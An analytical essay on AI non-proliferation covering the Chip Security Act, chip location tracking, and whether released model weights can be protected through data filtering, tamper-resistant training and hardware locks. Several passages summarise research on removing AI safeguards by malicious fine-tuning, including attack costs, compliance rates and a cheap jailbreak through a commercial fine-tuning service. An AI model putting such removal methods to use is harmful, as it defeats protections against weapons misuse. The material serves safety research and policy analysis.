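In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories. It required "chip security mechanisms" before export and obliged exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would also count. If the department chose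 audits, exporters could comply without any intrinsic feature.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" visits need not be a surprise, and that an operator with advance warning can move the evidence. She notes that nuclear inspections are random or come at very short notice. Her criticism is sound, although the department could still require unannounced audits when it writes the rules.

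The chip industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, replied in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

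Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November the company said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses signal delays and server data, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. This makes "infeasible" hard to defend for cooperative customers, but does not show that the tool would work against smugglers. Nvidia gave no start date, and the tool relies on signed reports that work only on the company's newer chips, according to Voltgrid News.

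Other critics worry about surveillance and compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in back door for law enforcement. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, answers that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a reasonable answer for location checks, which do not need to read what the chip is processing, but it would not cover a guarantee processor, which would need to monitor the work itself.

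By December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November it was one of three chip bills lawmakers were considering for the package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three export-control bills. Congress had not yet passed the package, and its final wording could still change what the Act requires.

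### Chips have no separate peaceful mode

The main objection to the nuclear comparison is that chips have no equivalent of low-enriched fuel, which is physically different from weapons material. The same chip can train a medical model and then a model for cyberattacks, using the same arithmetic.

Designers can instead check things such as the chip's location, the number of chips working together, or whether the work complies with a signed rule. These are easier to verify than the purpose of the work, but each check can miss the harm it is supposed to prevent.

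Location controls are the easiest to check and to get around. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases. Regulators have to deal with remote customers separately. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it will apply worldwide.

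Limiting how many chips can work together is closer to a nuclear barrier. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on the connections between chips, which would make it harder to combine thousands of them for one large training run. This resembles the quantity caps in the American uranium export rules of the 1950s. The limit would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computation that a dangerous model needs, and it would not stop specialised models that already need little computation.

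Signed rules could be more precise, but the guarantee processor would have to recognise forbidden work. It could probably enforce a limit on total computation. Telling a medical model from a biological weapons project would be much harder, especially if the owner disguised the work.

The objection is strongest if chips are compared with reactor fuel. Enrichment plants are a better match, and the comparison also follows from the uranium analogy. The same centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% can enrich it further for weapons, so, like chips, they have no separate peaceful mode. Governments control them mainly through export restrictions and inspections. If chips are like centrifuges, hardware-enabled mechanisms will be most useful where they help inspectors and export officials.

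## Can released model weights be made resistant to misuse?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment but acknowledge that there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights".

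The closest nuclear parallel to released weights is a bomb design, which people can also copy freely. But a design is of little use without fissile material, and Sastry and colleagues point out that access to design information has often not been enough for a country to build a weapon. Weights need no scarce material. The developer has already paid for training, which accounts for most of their cost, and running a finished model takes far less computing power. Someone with moderate machine-learning expertise can therefore skip the training that chip controls are supposed to make difficult.

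The nuclear distinction between outsiders and the host state is still useful for model weights. Stealing weights from a developer's servers is a failure of physical protection. The theft is harder to notice than a theft of plutonium because copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Anyone who downloads released weights is in the position of a host state with no inspectors. Any protection that still works after release must therefore be an intrinsic feature of the weights. The main candidates are filtering the training data, training the model to withstand tampering, and locking the weights to particular hardware.

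### Filtering the training data

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection is weak because fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, describes refusal training as often no more than a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. Developers can also act earlier by filtering the training data, which means removing documents about a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it.

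O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. Their software flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and even the most thorough use of that program added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

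The test of filtering used questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the harder version, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one 24%, about what guessing would achieve. On a multiple-choice version, the score fell less, from 43% to 35%. The average on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific papers about the missing subjects. The models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. One earlier safeguard, circuit breaking, is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues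 fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, which did not affect the filtered models.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers argue that people who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reasonable when the passage supplies a single fact, but less so when a capable model can combine many papers into a plan.

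Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes makes a model easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because specialised facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or compliant without any precise knowledge.

### What it costs to undo a filter

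The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and the same is true of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, so their attack used about this share of the original computation:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 1/1,800

The attack's share of chip time was larger, probably because the small run used its chips less efficiently. An attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is 1/460 of the 15,632 used for the original training. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the attack would cost about $100 and the original training about $47,000. Both are "very low" on the Generation IV cost scale, even for a small country.

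If the filter withstood this attack, undoing it by the same method takes more than 1/1,800 of the original computation. But a different method might take less, and O'Brien and colleagues think stronger attacks probably exist. They also say that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount", since anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost.

The fraction may also be smaller for larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Restoring medical knowledge took a smaller share of the original training computation in larger models. If a frontier model cost $100 million to train, an attack at 1/1,800 of that would cost about $56,000, or less if this trend held.

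Their other results are more encouraging. When they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, their largest model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computing power only to about 1/30. The effect of removing tokens grew with model size. These figures measure how much knowledge the filter removed, not how hard it is to restore. Still, restoring it took 13 times as many tokens as restoring knowledge removed by a leading method applied after training.

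Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers. The collection's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the wider project, which also covered other subjects and the test questions. Information about real weapons would probably be harder to collect. If so, the protection from filtering, like that from low enrichment, depends on the adversary. A filtered model could delay a novice for a long time, but a state weapons programme would already have the documents and experts.

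### Training a model to withstand tampering

A developer can also try to make refusals harder to remove. The usual approach is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the model's weights so that it behaves safely even after an attack. The best-known early version was TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested how durable such safeguards were. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this and other work found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and capable.

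A newer method, PATCHER, comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It first runs a long simulated attack and records how far the attack moved each weight. This set of changes is the "attack vector". PATCHER then trains the model to give safe answers both as it is and with the attack vector added. If θ stands for the weights, δ for the attack vector and L for the model's error on safe answers, the training minimises:

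α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked version counts. Earlier methods computed a new attack for every adjustment, so simulating long attacks took too much computation. PATCHER reuses each attack vector for many adjustments.

The researchers fine-tuned protected models on three harmful datasets and tested each on three sets of dangerous requests. After fine-tuning, the PATCHER models complied with 16 to 71% of the requests, depending on the combination. TAR models complied with 72 to 97%, worse than the 25 to 76% for models with only ordinary safety training. The paper's headline claim that PATCHER cuts successful attacks by 53 to 68% compared with the next-best method comes from only one of the three datasets. In its worst case, PATCHER reduced compliance from 76% to 71%. Most of the tests used a small model of 1.5 billion weights.

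Independent tests tend to be harsher. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, including TAR. They searched for the most effective version of each attack and counted only those that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, on a scale from 0 (a safe response) to 1 (a fully harmful one).

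TamperBench did not cover PATCHER, which appeared four months later, and it concentrated on refusals, so it provides little evidence about filtering. But Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. PATCHER and the filtering method in *Deep Ignorance* both need outside testing before anyone relies on them. The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* come from its researchers' own attacks.

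### Locking weights to hardware

A third idea is to make weights that run only on approved chips, so that a leaked copy is useless elsewhere. A developer might, for example, encrypt the weights and keep the key inside the chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the readiness of such models as "low", which on their scale means that no working prototype exists. They give the same rating to models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes.

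Permissive action links, which are cryptographic locks on nuclear weapons, are a precedent for this kind of lock. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that the United States shared them with the Soviet Union, and quotes Jason Matheny, a former US national security official, who wants an equivalent for AI. Hardware-locked weights would come close, but they would be more fragile. A lock on a warhead protects one object that soldiers also guard, while a lock on weights would have to hold on every approved chip, because a single unlocked copy could spread everywhere. Locking the weights would also make a release less open, since people could use the model only on approved hardware.

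### OpenAI's worst-case test

Since no intrinsic feature is reliable yet, a developer can instead estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which the researchers acted as a skilled attacker with OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

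The researchers reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. In biology, the altered model improved considerably but still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. In outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. Training for cyberattacks achieved little, and neither the altered model nor o3 could complete any of the exercises on simulated networks without hints.

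According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This finding contributed to the decision to release the original model.

The release therefore relied on the model's limited ability, much as American exporters in the 1950s relied on uranium shipments being too small for a bomb. This approach is sound only while models remain that limited. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models as "High" in biology. Hossain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the best open-weight models were only several months behind closed ones.

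The study also raises a doubt about filtering. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biological datasets, yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This suggests that reducing a subject in the training data achieves much less than removing it. It does not refute O'Brien and colleagues, whose word list caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a test. Wallace and colleagues did not try putting the filtered documents back, so a determined attacker might do better.

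OpenAI also compared the altered model with existing open-weight models and judged that the release added little risk. Such comparisons can mislead if every developer makes them. If each new release scores three points above the best open model before it, each step looks small, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

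### Controls before and instead of release

Extrinsic measures are easier to apply before the weights are public. In a staged release, the developer first gives a few testers access to the model, then offers it more widely through its own servers, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. Every stage except the last is reversible. O'Brien and colleagues quote a warning from the International AI Safety Report that, after publication, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer therefore has to anticipate attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is a good reason to test longer and set a higher standard for publishing weights than for selling access, but it does not show that every release is a mistake.

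A developer can also keep the weights private and sell only access to the model. It can then monitor requests, block some of them and suspend users, much as a nuclear fuel supplier can refuse the next delivery. Barnett and colleagues rate both selling access only and limiting open release as technically ready, whereas securing weights against theft still needs significant work.

Offering a model only through a provider does not by itself make it safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research by Qi and colleagues, who removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not address the main weakness. But a provider that discovers such an attack can withdraw the altered model and screen later requests, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do.

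Coordination among suppliers is the weakest of these measures. Nuclear suppliers can slow a buyer down because only a few countries make the equipment, and a supplier outside the agreement still has to build and ship each machine. But if nine of ten leading AI developers withhold a dangerous model and the tenth publishes the weights of an equivalent one, anyone can download it. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chip exports.

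The number of possible suppliers may also grow. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that better algorithms would let more people train small but capable models, which regulations based on large-scale computing power would miss. An agreement that left out Chinese developers would mainly restrain its own members, but it could still delay the most capable models if they were ahead.

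### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, and that very little can stop a model from spreading once a developer has released it. They would rather regulate behaviour, and one precedent is the 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. The pledge restrained the two countries' conduct without trying to remove their ability to carry out such attacks. Klyman and Piliero also want governments to require risk assessments before companies deploy advanced models.

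They exaggerate one of the differences by describing reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, although some countries use it to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel. Their point about release is stronger, but norms of behaviour also leave a gap, because a pledge between governments would not restrain a criminal or terrorist who had downloaded a model. Filtering is likely to help most against these people.

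Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no such input, and they prefer standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications. This is a serious objection to supplier agreements on weights, but not to filtering training data, which a developer can do without controlling what anyone else does. However, filtering protects only that developer's model, and a user who wants the missing knowledge can choose a different one.

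Gomes makes the opposite complaint, that restricting open weights may increase the risk. Few countries can train advanced models, so for many others open weights are the most practical way to gain some independence from foreign providers. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unmonitored tools and to suppliers outside Western regulation. The evidence is indirect and includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what would happen if developers stopped publishing their most capable weights.

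As an alternative, Gomes proposes leaving the weights open and building safeguards into chips, with an international body similar to the IAEA to oversee them. This would rely on the hardware-enabled mechanisms that other researchers have proposed for data-centre chips. But Gomes also reports that people can now run smaller open-weight models on consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy, so the controls would not cover a model that runs on a home computer.
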